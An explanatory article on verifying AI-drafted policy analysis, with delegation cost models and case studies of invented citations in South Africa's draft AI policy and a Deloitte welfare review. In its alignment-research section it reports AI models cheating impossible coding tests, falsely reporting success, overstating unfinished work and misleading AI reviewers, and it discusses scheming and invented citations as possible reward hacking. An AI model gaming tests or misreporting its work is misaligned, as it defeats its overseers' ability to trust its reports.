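# Checking AI-produced AI governance and policy analysis

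## What policy analysis claims, and how each kind of claim can be checked

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Policy analysis informs it through reports on a problem and what other countries have done about it, draft legal provisions, evaluations of existing rules, and forecasts of what a new rule would do. Civil servants, think tanks, consultancies and academics used to write all of this. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft all these kinds of document, often in minutes and for a few dollars.

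A cheap draft helps only a reader who can find out whether it is right. The draft's verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to do so. An official can look up a cited statute in a morning, but finding out whether the statute reduced accidents may take ten years, or may never happen. Resolution is the event or finding that settles whether a claim was correct, and claims differ as much in when they resolve as in their verification cost. Both differences affect delegation, which here means acting on AI-produced work without a person redoing it, whether or not the work is checked.

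### One memo, several kinds of claim

Suppose an official asks an AI system for a memo on incident reporting, a rule that would require companies developing advanced AI to tell a government agency when one of their systems causes or nearly causes serious harm. This hypothetical memo cites 40 sources on existing reporting schemes, including aviation's. It includes a draft clause requiring developers to notify the agency within 72 hours of learning of a serious incident. It also contains an estimate that the rule would cut serious incidents by a fifth within three years, and a judgment that the legislature could pass it in the current session.

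Cited facts are the easiest claims to check. An existence check, which confirms that a source is real and correctly described, takes a few minutes, and almost anyone can do it. A support check takes longer because someone has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim. At ten minutes a source, 40 sources take most of a working day, so either check can be finished within a day.

Checking the draft clause takes a lawyer some hours or a few days. The lawyer can settle whether the cross-references and defined terms work, but not always what the clause means. For example, it may be unclear whether a company "becomes aware" of an incident when an engineer sees the log or when the engineer's manager reads the email about it. A good lawyer will notice the ambiguity and predict how a court would read it, but only a court or the agency can settle it, perhaps years later, and only if somebody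 brings a dispute.

A statistician or a specialist in regulation could test the reasoning behind the estimate by spending a week on the data, the arithmetic and the assumption that lessons from aviation carry over to software. The figure of one fifth can be checked against outcomes only after the rule has been in force for three years, and even then the result is hard to interpret. If companies start reporting what they once kept quiet, the recorded count may rise while the harm falls. An evaluator also has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes. If the legislature rejects the rule, the estimate can never be checked against outcomes.

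The last claim concerns political feasibility, meaning whether the people and institutions whose agreement the proposal needs would let it be adopted and carried out. Legislative staff and others whose work involves counting votes can give an opinion in a few phone calls. Whether their opinion, or the memo's, can be tested depends on the wording. "A 60% chance of passage by 31 December" can be checked against the outcome on that date, and an official who keeps a long run of such forecasts can examine their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. "Could pass" is much harder to refute, especially if nobody introduces the bill and no vote takes place.

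A memo can also mislead its reader by leaving something out. For example, an existing cybersecurity law may already require the same companies to report many of the same incidents to a different agency. The memo could omit this even if all 40 citations were sound and the clause was well drafted. Checking the stated claims won't reveal an omission. Finding one takes a reader who already knows the field or a second analysis done from scratch, and by then the check takes about as much work as writing the memo without AI.

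So some of the memo's claims are harder to verify than others. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, make this point about AI systems that carry out scientific research. They rank checks in eight tiers, from strongest to weakest: formal proof checkers, executable tests, physical experiments, grounding in cited sources, learned scoring models, expert human judgment, weak signals such as agreement among several AI agents, and a model's own opinion of the work. They rank checks rather than systems because one output usually needs several checks. For instance, a program can certify that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement captures the conjecture the mathematician had in mind. Ding and colleagues repeatedly see an unchecked claim gain credibility from the best-checked claim beside it. In the memo, 40 citations that check out would make the figure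 of one fifth seem more credible, even if nobody had checked it.

Very little in the memo ranks high on this ladder. The arithmetic behind the estimate can be checked with an executable test. The citations sit at the fourth tier, and the clause and the feasibility judgment rest on expert opinion. Ding and colleagues discuss a case similar to the effect estimate, in which an AI agent predicts the result of a clinical trial nobody has run. A reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the inference from it is not plainly fallacious. She can't confirm the prediction, because that would take the trial the prediction is meant to inform. The reviewer of a law not yet adopted has the same problem, with the added difficulty that legislatures, unlike hospitals, seldom run randomised trials.

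### Why AI safety plans depend on checking

Much of the careful thinking about this problem comes from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If AI capabilities advance quickly, human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up, so a leading proposal is to have AI systems do the alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that this proposal has a real chance of working and that it depends heavily on whether people can evaluate what the AI systems produce. Without good evaluation, a system may appeal to its reviewers' biases, cheat on their tests, or produce work they don't know how to judge.

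He divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number go up" work by whether a crisp metric improves. They judge "normal science" by experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and have a good record of telling strong work from weak. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing, with no answer available to show who was right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that physicists could test. Questions in futurism do have true answers, but they aren't available when somebody has to judge the work.

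In policy analysis, a study of a reporting rule already in force resembles a weak form of normal science. Carlsmith notes that economists often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist. A forecast of the effects of a rule that hasn't been adopted is close to futurism. Even able people disagree widely and persistently in conceptual fields like futurism, so an expert's review provides less assurance there than in physics.

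When readers can't judge a piece of work directly, they judge it by where it came from. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work itself. In Carlsmith's example, a detective counts the detail and consistency of Bob's alibi in Bob's favour, partly because Bob probably couldn't invent so much consistent detail, though a superintelligent Bob could. Officials often reason in the same way. A fluent, well-organised memo from a human analyst is some evidence that the analyst spent a week on the subject, but fluency from a language model is not evidence of similar effort.

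Carlsmith does not rule out automating conceptual work. Researchers could first automate experimental work and use it to improve their evaluation methods. They might plant subtle errors in arguments and measure whether people with AI help find them. They might also build simulated societies and test toy policy predictions by running the simulation forward. Planting errors looks practical today, and any office could test its own reviewers this way. Simulated societies would show whether a supervision method works in the simulation, but this would not establish that it works for predictions about a real parliament.

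Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, are more pessimistic. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree whether an answer is correct, to fuzzy, where there are no clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Problems arise with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people also misjudge in systematic ways. On these tasks, a human reviewer's approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

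Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors to be more common in AI work of this kind than in human work, and some of their reasons apply to policy with little change. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones people fail to notice. Models also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't think to look for, and they produce so much text that reviewers hurry. The subtlest reason is that errors can be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe, all resting on one unstated assumption. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Similarly, ten AI-written memos that all put the effect of incident reporting at one fifth could agree because they borrowed the same aviation figure, or because the same model wrote them all.

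Their evidence on current behaviour comes mostly from domains where success is easier to judge. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The models had no honest way to succeed at these tasks, so the rates don't indicate how often a policy memo will be wrong. They do show what some models did when the honest answer was "I couldn't do this", which is often the right answer when the data are too poor to estimate a policy's effect.

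Their premise that alignment offers no safe way to learn by failing applies only partly to policy. They argue that in most fields later work exposes earlier mistakes, but in alignment a wrong verdict could release a dangerous system. A legislature that adopts a clumsy reporting rule can amend it two years later. Such corrections offer less protection as the stakes rise, because a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe may not clearly prove inadequate until the catastrophe happens.

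In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for relying on AI even where people can't check it. He defines full deference as having AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. He argues mostly from necessity, because refusing to defer becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible as systems grow more capable. If there is no time to spare, he thinks deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed is probably the best option left. He calls the risks of doing this in a rush huge and would much rather buy time.

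In his account, people can defer to AI systems on some tasks and keep others, such as the big strategic choices, for themselves. He sets two broad conditions for deferring. The systems must not be scheming, that is, secretly working toward their own goals while appearing to cooperate. They must also be competent and well aligned on messy questions with poor feedback, with judgment on a par with the best human experts. To test the second condition, he would have AI systems work in comparable fields where people already know the answers, or try to reproduce unpublished research. He also likes forecasting as a test, because forecasts are easy to score once the event has happened and making good ones draws on the same judgment as strategic work that can't be scored. He would also vary how closely people supervise a system in training and observe how its behaviour changes, to estimate how it would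 behave on tasks no one can supervise.

Greenblatt mostly rejects the common objection that human experts disagree too much for anyone to say what good judgment is, because human researchers doing the same work would face the same disagreement. His reply is fair, and it also applies to political feasibility. Two experienced lobbyists may differ over a bill's chances, but that is no special reason to avoid asking a model. He also raises a harder problem. For some projects, checking several years' worth of work would take people months or years, because the checker has to absorb nearly all the context the author had. Checking then takes almost as much effort as doing the work, much as it does with omissions in the memo.

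His own experience of AI systems in early 2026 gives little reason to defer to them on such work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reported that the apparent quality of AI outputs was improving faster than their actual quality, especially where checking is hard. The models he mainly used, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, made unfinished work sound better than it was and played down problems. AI reviewers were often misled by the write-ups, sometimes even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. This is one heavy user's account of models that have since been superseded, on tasks he chose for their difficulty. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year. But assessing political feasibility is a task where human experts disagree and a quick human check achieves little, and he thought similar behaviour was very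 likely to persist on tasks of that kind.

A reader's reply beneath *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* distinguishes work that is hard to check only at first from work that stays hard to check. Much hard-to-check work is of the first kind. Nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but six months later some of its predictions have come true or failed, and the decisions based on it have had consequences. Waiting doesn't make the second kind easier to check, because experts disagree about it today and will still disagree in two years.

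Some policy claims can be checked only after a delay, and others can never be checked. A forecast that a bill will pass by 31 December can be checked on that date, but a claim that the bill could have passed with a better sponsor can't be settled. An estimate of a policy's effect on incidents can be only partly checked. After three years, evaluators will know how many incidents occurred but not how many would have occurred without the policy, so they will still have to argue about the effect, though with better evidence than they had at the start. Checking a claim late can still teach people which systems to trust next time, but it doesn't help an official who has to act within days.

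### When delegation pays

What should that official do? A simple rule compares two expected costs. Delegate when

AI cost + checking cost + (error rate × share of errors missed × loss per error)

is less than

cost of human work + (human error rate × loss per error).

Deciding whether to delegate analysis to an AI system also requires estimating the expected loss from human analysts' errors, which people often leave out. Comparing the AI system's errors with perfection makes delegation look worse than it is.

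The following example applies the rule to two parts of the memo. Every figure is invented. The human error rates include only errors that remain after ordinary review by colleagues.

| Invented figures, costs in dollars | Cited facts | Effect estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI cost | 20 | 50 |
| Checking cost | 400 | 5,000 |
| AI error rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 80% |
| Loss per error | 10,000 | 200,000 |
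| **Expected cost, delegated and checked** | **720** | **69,050** |
| Cost of human work | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Human error rate | 5% | 30% |
| **Expected cost, human work** | **2,500** | **75,000** |

Delegating the cited facts to the AI system is clearly the better choice, but only because its work is checked. The AI system is far less reliable than the human here, but a junior researcher can catch nine in ten of its errors in a day. Without that check, every error would get through, the expected loss would rise to 3,000 dollars, and the total of 3,020 dollars would exceed what the human would cost.

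The rule also favours delegating the effect estimate, by about 6,000 dollars, but that result is fragile. If the reviewer misses 90% of the errors instead of 80%, the total rises to 77,050 dollars and the human is cheaper. The rule also assumes that every caught error gets fixed at no cost. If a person has to redo the estimate whenever the reviewer catches a mistake, and gets it wrong as often as human analysts usually do, that adds 1,200 dollars in labour and 4,800 in expected loss. The total is then 75,050 dollars, the same as for the human. The same corrections bring the total for the cited facts to 1,395 dollars, still well under 2,500.

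*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a formal model to show that this kind of sudden reversal is general. In the model, a worker chooses how likely she is to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but each added unit catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. When she catches an error, she redoes the task herself. For any given level of checking, her expected benefit changes linearly with the probability of delegating, so her best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in how well she detects errors can switch her best choice from one to the other.

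In the model, the worker's interests also differ from her employer's. She puts in the effort of checking, while the institution bears much of the loss from failure, so she may rationally check too little and delegate too much. Huang and colleagues show that AI access can then make her work less valuable to the institution even while it makes her better off. This result is theoretical, and its numerical examples are illustrative, but policy offices fit the description well. An analyst who skips the support check saves an afternoon, but if the law turns out badly, the public is harmed, probably after the analyst has moved to another job.

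The 80% is the least well supported number in the table, because measuring the share of errors a reviewer misses requires knowing what those errors were. A second, slower reader can find missed citation errors, but missed errors in effect estimates come to light years later, if at all. Planting known errors in a draft gives a figure sooner, but people will plant the kinds of errors they think of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect a model's own errors to be different. In that case, the test would overstate how well the reviewer catches the model's errors.

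### What a track record can prove

The error rate itself ought to be easier to estimate, because an office can count past mistakes. An office that has used a system for a while has often found none, but this doesn't show that the rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a classic 1983 warning against that inference. Medical researchers have long asked instead how high the true rate could be without making the clean record implausible.

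If a system errs at rate p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Find the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced an error at least 95% of the time, so this value serves as a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. With ten cases the bound is about 26%, and with three it is about 63%, because a system that gets 63% of cases wrong still has a one-in-twenty chance of getting its first three right. Establishing that an error rate is small therefore takes many cases. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of error-free trials needed to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

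An office needs a longer record when the human alternative costs less. In the invented example, human work costs 75,000 dollars. After three clean effect estimates, the expected cost of delegation could be anywhere between about 5,000 and 106,000 dollars, so the office can't tell which option costs less. After six, even the upper end would be below 75,000 dollars. Six estimates are enough only because the human analysts in the example are wrong 30% of the time. An office delegating legal drafting, where a competent lawyer might err once in fifty clauses, would need a far longer record.

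The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that they resemble the work to come. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same bound for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not independent trials. Thirty memos about incident reporting that draw on the same dozen sources are not independent either. If they share a central assumption, an error in it would undermine them all, so the record may be little better evidence than a single case. Success on routine briefings is also poor evidence about an unusual one.

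An office can gather 300 cases for quick checks, since eight memos like the imaginary one contain 320 citations. Resolved policy outcomes accumulate very slowly, and even GPS-Bench, a purpose-built test of forecasts about AI legislation, has only a small number of them. By the time enough three-year outcomes have resolved to form a track record, the developer has usually long since replaced the model. Greenblatt complained about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in April 2026, and the following month Bowkis and colleagues cited results for Opus 4.7.

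Testing a new model on old questions is unreliable because of leakage, which means that the model has already seen, in training or in its input, the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Hindcast* (2026), a method for testing AI forecasters on archived prediction markets, addresses this problem: each new model trains on more recent data, so questions that were safe for this year's model leak into next year's. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) identify many routes for leakage and add that, even without it, test scores are hard to extrapolate to real-world forecasting.

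*Hindcast* partly avoids this problem by freezing the information available at a chosen past date and scoring each new model on markets that resolve after its release. This works well for questions that run for weeks. But on a three-year question about a reporting rule, a model trained up to a month before the question resolves has already seen nearly three years of news about the rule, so its forecast is closer to a report on the present.

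When the model changes, an office can keep using some of what it has learned, such as how often its support checks catch planted errors, because that rate describes the staff and the procedure rather than the model. But the office has to plant new errors for each new model, copied from mistakes that model has made.

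## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy: checking that sources exist

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published an 86-page draft national AI policy in its official gazette and gave the public two months to comment. Sixteen days later the responsible minister withdrew the draft because at least six of the 67 sources in its reference list did not exist. One person could have checked in less than a day whether each of the 67 existed.

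### From publication to withdrawal

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the draft, building on a 2024 government framework. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment on 25 March and at a special sitting on 1 April, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) by the government news agency SAnews.

Outsiders found the fault within two weeks of publication. According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, the civil rights group Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in the draft. The next day, the news site News24 reported that the reference list contained fictitious sources, citing experts who thought AI had probably invented them. Some entries named real journals, such as *AI & Society* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose editors confirmed that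 they had never published the articles. Editors can say what their journals have published, so their confirmation settled the matter. A failed search would not have done so, because an index may be incomplete.

Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. He thought the most likely explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification, and he promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. In May he told parliament outright that the drafting had involved irresponsible use of generative AI. TechCentral reported that he had appointed an independent panel of AI researchers, lawyers and governance specialists to rebuild the policy.

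*South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) puts the earliest date for a new public draft about eleven months after the first one appeared. Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) predicts that the policy's basic direction will survive because it came from the 2024 framework. If that is right, the invented sources had little effect on the draft's content, and an editor could have deleted them without changing any provisions.

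### The reviews before publication

The draft had passed the department's quality assurance, the minister's office and Cabinet, but nobody had looked up the sources. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, quoted the minister, Malatsi, as saying that his office had given the department robust feedback from the first draft. The headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from the minister's own explanation.

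All these reviewers were presumably reading for substance. A Cabinet minister asks whether the country needs a new AI regulator and who will pay for it, and has no reason to look up an article in a philosophy journal. More reviewers of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have skipped the same pages. The reviewers' shared oversight resembles the correlated errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

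Experts miss hallucinated citations too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found them in papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. A few weeks earlier, the company had found 50 in submissions to another conference, ICLR, after peer reviewers had missed them. Few people know more about how language models fail than the reviewers at these conferences. ICLR then hired GPTZero to check future submissions, making citation checking a separate job.

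### How an automated check works

Software can do much of an existence check. The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Split each reference into its fields: authors, title, journal or publisher, year, and identifier. The most useful identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for each article. Free programs such as AnyStyle can do the splitting from plain text.
2. Search for the title and the DOI in open databases. Crossref is a registry of DOIs, and OpenAlex is a broad catalogue of scholarly work.
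3. Compare the best match with the reference, field by field. A slightly different year suggests a typing error. A title that matches nothing, in a journal the database covers fully, suggests an invention.
4. For a web page, open the address. If it is dead, look for a saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.
5. Pass everything still in doubt to a person.

Most of the difficulty is in comparing a citation with the real publication. Nature (2026) described how a researcher named Cabanac found a citation to his own work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A program that accepted any roughly similar title would have accepted this citation.

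A stricter program makes the opposite mistake. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, cites a test across 931 papers in which the DOI consistently had the worst results of any field. A reference with a wrong DOI therefore often describes a real article. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), models that cited real papers tended to get the first author right and invent the co-authors. In such cases the source exists, but the reference fails an existence check as defined here because the description is wrong.

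*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, shows how much human work the last step can involve. Its researchers began with 904 references that appeared to cite the field's own journals and conferences but had not been linked by their software to the main publisher's records. They looked up each title in Semantic Scholar, another scholarly database, and set aside those with a credible record. A second reviewer then searched for the rest in databases, on publishers' pages and on the open web. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found nothing and the entry contained provably false details, so merely incomplete references did not count. This rule protects authors from false accusations but undercounts hallucinated references.

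### Where the lookup fails

Citations are harder to check in policy documents than in research papers because policy documents cite so much grey literature, meaning reports that ministries, think tanks and international bodies publish outside journals. Many of these reports have no DOI, and scholarly databases cover them patchily. South Africa's 2024 framework is a real document, but it sits on a department's website, and a Crossref search might well find nothing. If the department reorganised its website, the link would stop working. The software would then flag the real framework just as it would flag an invented one.

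So a missing record is strong evidence that a journal article doesn't exist, but weak evidence that a ministry report doesn't. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests how well AI models answer questions about Thai law, counts a citation as hallucinated if the law is not in its statute collection or has no such section. It excludes citations that can't be confirmed or ruled out using the collection. A policy office also needs an "undecided" category, and someone to investigate the citations in it.

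A lookup can also seem to confirm a source that doesn't exist, because Google Scholar creates records for works it has found only in reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) traced one such record. Its two supposed authors had written on similar topics, but the work matched no real publication. Some of the papers citing it dated from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A careful checker therefore looks for the document itself or the publisher's record of it.

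There is little sign so far that this is getting worse as invented references enter published papers and new models learn from them. The biomedical study found that models rarely repeated fabrications already in circulation and generally made up new ones, which databases are unlikely to contain.

### What the check would have cost

At five minutes a reference, checking all 67 by hand takes about five and a half hours, or about 280 dollars if the checker's time costs 50 dollars an hour. Suppose software clears 40 entries in a few minutes and leaves 27 difficult ones that take ten minutes each. The checker still spends four and a half hours, mostly looking for grey literature, so the software saves only about an hour. But an office in a hurry could start with the journal articles that the software failed to match, which in South Africa would have exposed some of the fakes almost immediately.

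Longer documents take more time to check. In 2025 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a report on digital threats with 492 footnotes. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found 26 of them incorrect. Checking all 492 by hand takes 41 hours, or about a working week.

Even so, a reviewer can find a faulty reference without checking the whole list. The table assumes that she picks references at random, spends five minutes on each, and recognises every faulty one she picks.

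| References sampled | Time | Chance of finding at least one fault: South Africa (6 of 67) | ENISA (26 of 492) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 25 minutes | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 64% | 42% |
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 89% | 67% |
| 30 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 98% | 81% |

One invented source is reason enough to stop and check every reference, so checking a random sample of 20 would very probably have saved the South African draft from withdrawal. Sampling is much less reliable when only one reference is fake, because a random sample of 20 from 67 would miss it 70% of the time.

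About 9% of references were faulty in South Africa's draft and 5% in ENISA's report, but the counts are not quite comparable because South Africa's six were all invented, while ENISA's 26 included some that were wrong in other ways. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, notes that ENISA issued a revised version with some of the links corrected. ENISA kept its report despite having more than four times as many faulty references as South Africa, which withdrew its draft, probably because such errors are especially embarrassing in a national AI policy. An official estimating the damage from such errors should consider who will read the document as well as how many errors it contains.

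### How common invented references are

The best figures on fabricated references come from medicine, where indexing is unusually thorough. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million papers and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (Price, 2026), in 2023 one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent paper. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

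These rates are per paper, and the rate per reference is far lower. In a later article, Tay put the audit's total at 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. He also described a 2026 preprint by Zhao and colleagues, who audited 111 million references from four large collections of papers. They conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025.

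The audits measure how many fake references get past authors, reviewers and editors combined. They don't give a language model's error rate, because many of the papers involved no AI and some authors who did use it will have removed the fakes before submitting. An office deciding whether to delegate a draft to a model also needs to know that error rate, and the recent evidence on it seems at first to conflict.

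On 28 November 2026, *Weekend reads* (2026) from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, listed an item headlined "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The item probably refers to a Stanford study from earlier that month, Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), which retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 newer models. In one of those findings, from 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricated citations, though some models still did.

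They class the 2023 finding as "expired", which means only that a fifth or less of the original effect remains on their fitted trend. The original figure was 55%, so the finding would count as expired even if a typical model still invented 11% of its references, a larger share than in the South African draft. The statement that recent models rarely fabricate references is better evidence than the label.

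*NitiBench+* supports the optimistic reading, at least for the strongest models. Without a search tool, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of their citations to Thai law. With one, all 13 proprietary models were at or near zero. Some small open models still invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited when they had the tool, because they seldom or never used it.

The biomedical study found much worse results than the Thai one. It tested 26 models without web search, and the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Small models account for part of the difference from the Thai results, and so does the task. A country has a limited number of statutes, and the important ones appear often in training data. There are millions of biomedical papers, and a model has to recall the full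 author list of one of them. Policy work requires both kinds of recall. A strong model will probably get a famous statute right from memory, but it is less likely to do so with an obscure think-tank report from last year.

A strong model with search should therefore invent very few sources, but a long list may still contain a fake. If each reference had a 0.2% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a list of 67 would have about a one-in-eight chance of containing at least one fake. For ENISA's 492 footnotes, the chance would be 63%. The official who signs the document also may not know which model a colleague or contractor used, or whether it searched. An older model may well have produced the fakes in the South African draft. Schutters (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, noted that the department's AI policy lead was already discussing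 the policy's development in 2025.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents and checked the references automatically. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. An official who tells a model to cite a source for every sentence may therefore get more references to sources that don't exist.

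### Why nobody checked

Until recently, it was reasonable not to check that sources exist. Human authors misspell names and get years wrong, but they rarely invent a whole article, since inventing a convincing one takes about as much trouble as finding a real one. A tidy reference list was therefore decent evidence that somebody had done the reading. It no longer is, because language models can easily invent convincing references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that training may encourage this, because developers reward answers that look well supported, and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up.

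By April 2026, though, the danger was well known. The press had covered ENISA's footnotes and a White House report on children's health that cited non-existent studies, and Deloitte had already had to correct a report for the Australian government. A department writing a national AI policy almost certainly knew of at least one of these cases. It seems more likely that each reviewer assumed checking the sources was someone else's job. This also fits Huang and colleagues' model, since the minister, rather than the drafter, answers for the result.

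Publishing a draft for comment is a kind of check, and it worked without extra work for the department's staff. The department had called the draft a "work in progress", so its officials may have expected readers to find mistakes. But mistakes found this way become public. Courts have a similar problem, even though each side's lawyers have a strong reason to look up the other's citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, counted more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. A policy draft has no opposing lawyer to check its citations before it is published.

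Topaz's team calls for automated reference checks before publication and for screening of papers already in print, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. A government office could do much the same without buying anything. It could require the drafter to attach a link to the publisher's record or a saved copy for every reference, and have a second person open ten of these at random before the draft goes to the minister.

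## Deloitte's Australian welfare review: checking that sources support the conclusions

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published a 237-page review of the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their unemployment payments. DEWR had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 (US$290,000) to find out whether the system followed law and policy. The review cited academic works that don't exist and attributed to a Federal Court judge a passage she never wrote. An existence check would have caught the invented works. But after Deloitte corrected the references, people still disagreed about whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Answering that question requires a support check.

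### How the errors came to light

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) he knew at once that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret". He could tell this quickly because he already knew her work. He went on to find up to 20 errors in the review.

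The worst error concerned *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robodebt, an earlier scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), Deloitte quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a document that has no such paragraphs. The case ended in consent orders, which record terms the parties have agreed, so there was no judgment to quote. In three places, Deloitte also gave a case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. Anyone who looked up only the number would have found a real case and might not have noticed the error.

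DEWR staff looked at the footnotes before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting faults, nine of them broken links, according to files DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law. Clicking links could not expose the invented books and articles, because their footnotes had no links.

Staff checked the references one by one only after the newspaper asked questions in August. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, reported that this "quick review" found 59 potential errors. In their table, staff listed 46 in the main report and 13 in a shorter companion document, the Statement of Assurance. Staff could not find the source in a little under half of the cases. Many of the rest were minor, such as a wrong year or the wrong parliamentary committee.

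The table also shows how unreliable a hurried check that sources exist can be. Deloitte cited one Ombudsman's report five times with the same wrong number, and the staff flagged the citation three times and passed it twice. They also passed two references that placed the same article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney in different journals. At least one of those references was wrong, unless he published the article twice under the same title.

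DEWR put a corrected version on its website on 3 October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that it removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes, rewrote the reference list, and added a disclosure that the work had involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of its fee. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records a further corrected version in February 2026.

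### What Deloitte used AI for

The new disclosure covered only one of two uses of AI. Deloitte described both in a letter of 2 September that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. With DEWR's agreement, the Deloitte team had used a tool based on ChatGPT, running on DEWR's own systems, to help analyse the welfare system's code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of the *Amato* case, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, the team gave the model its source list and draft citations.

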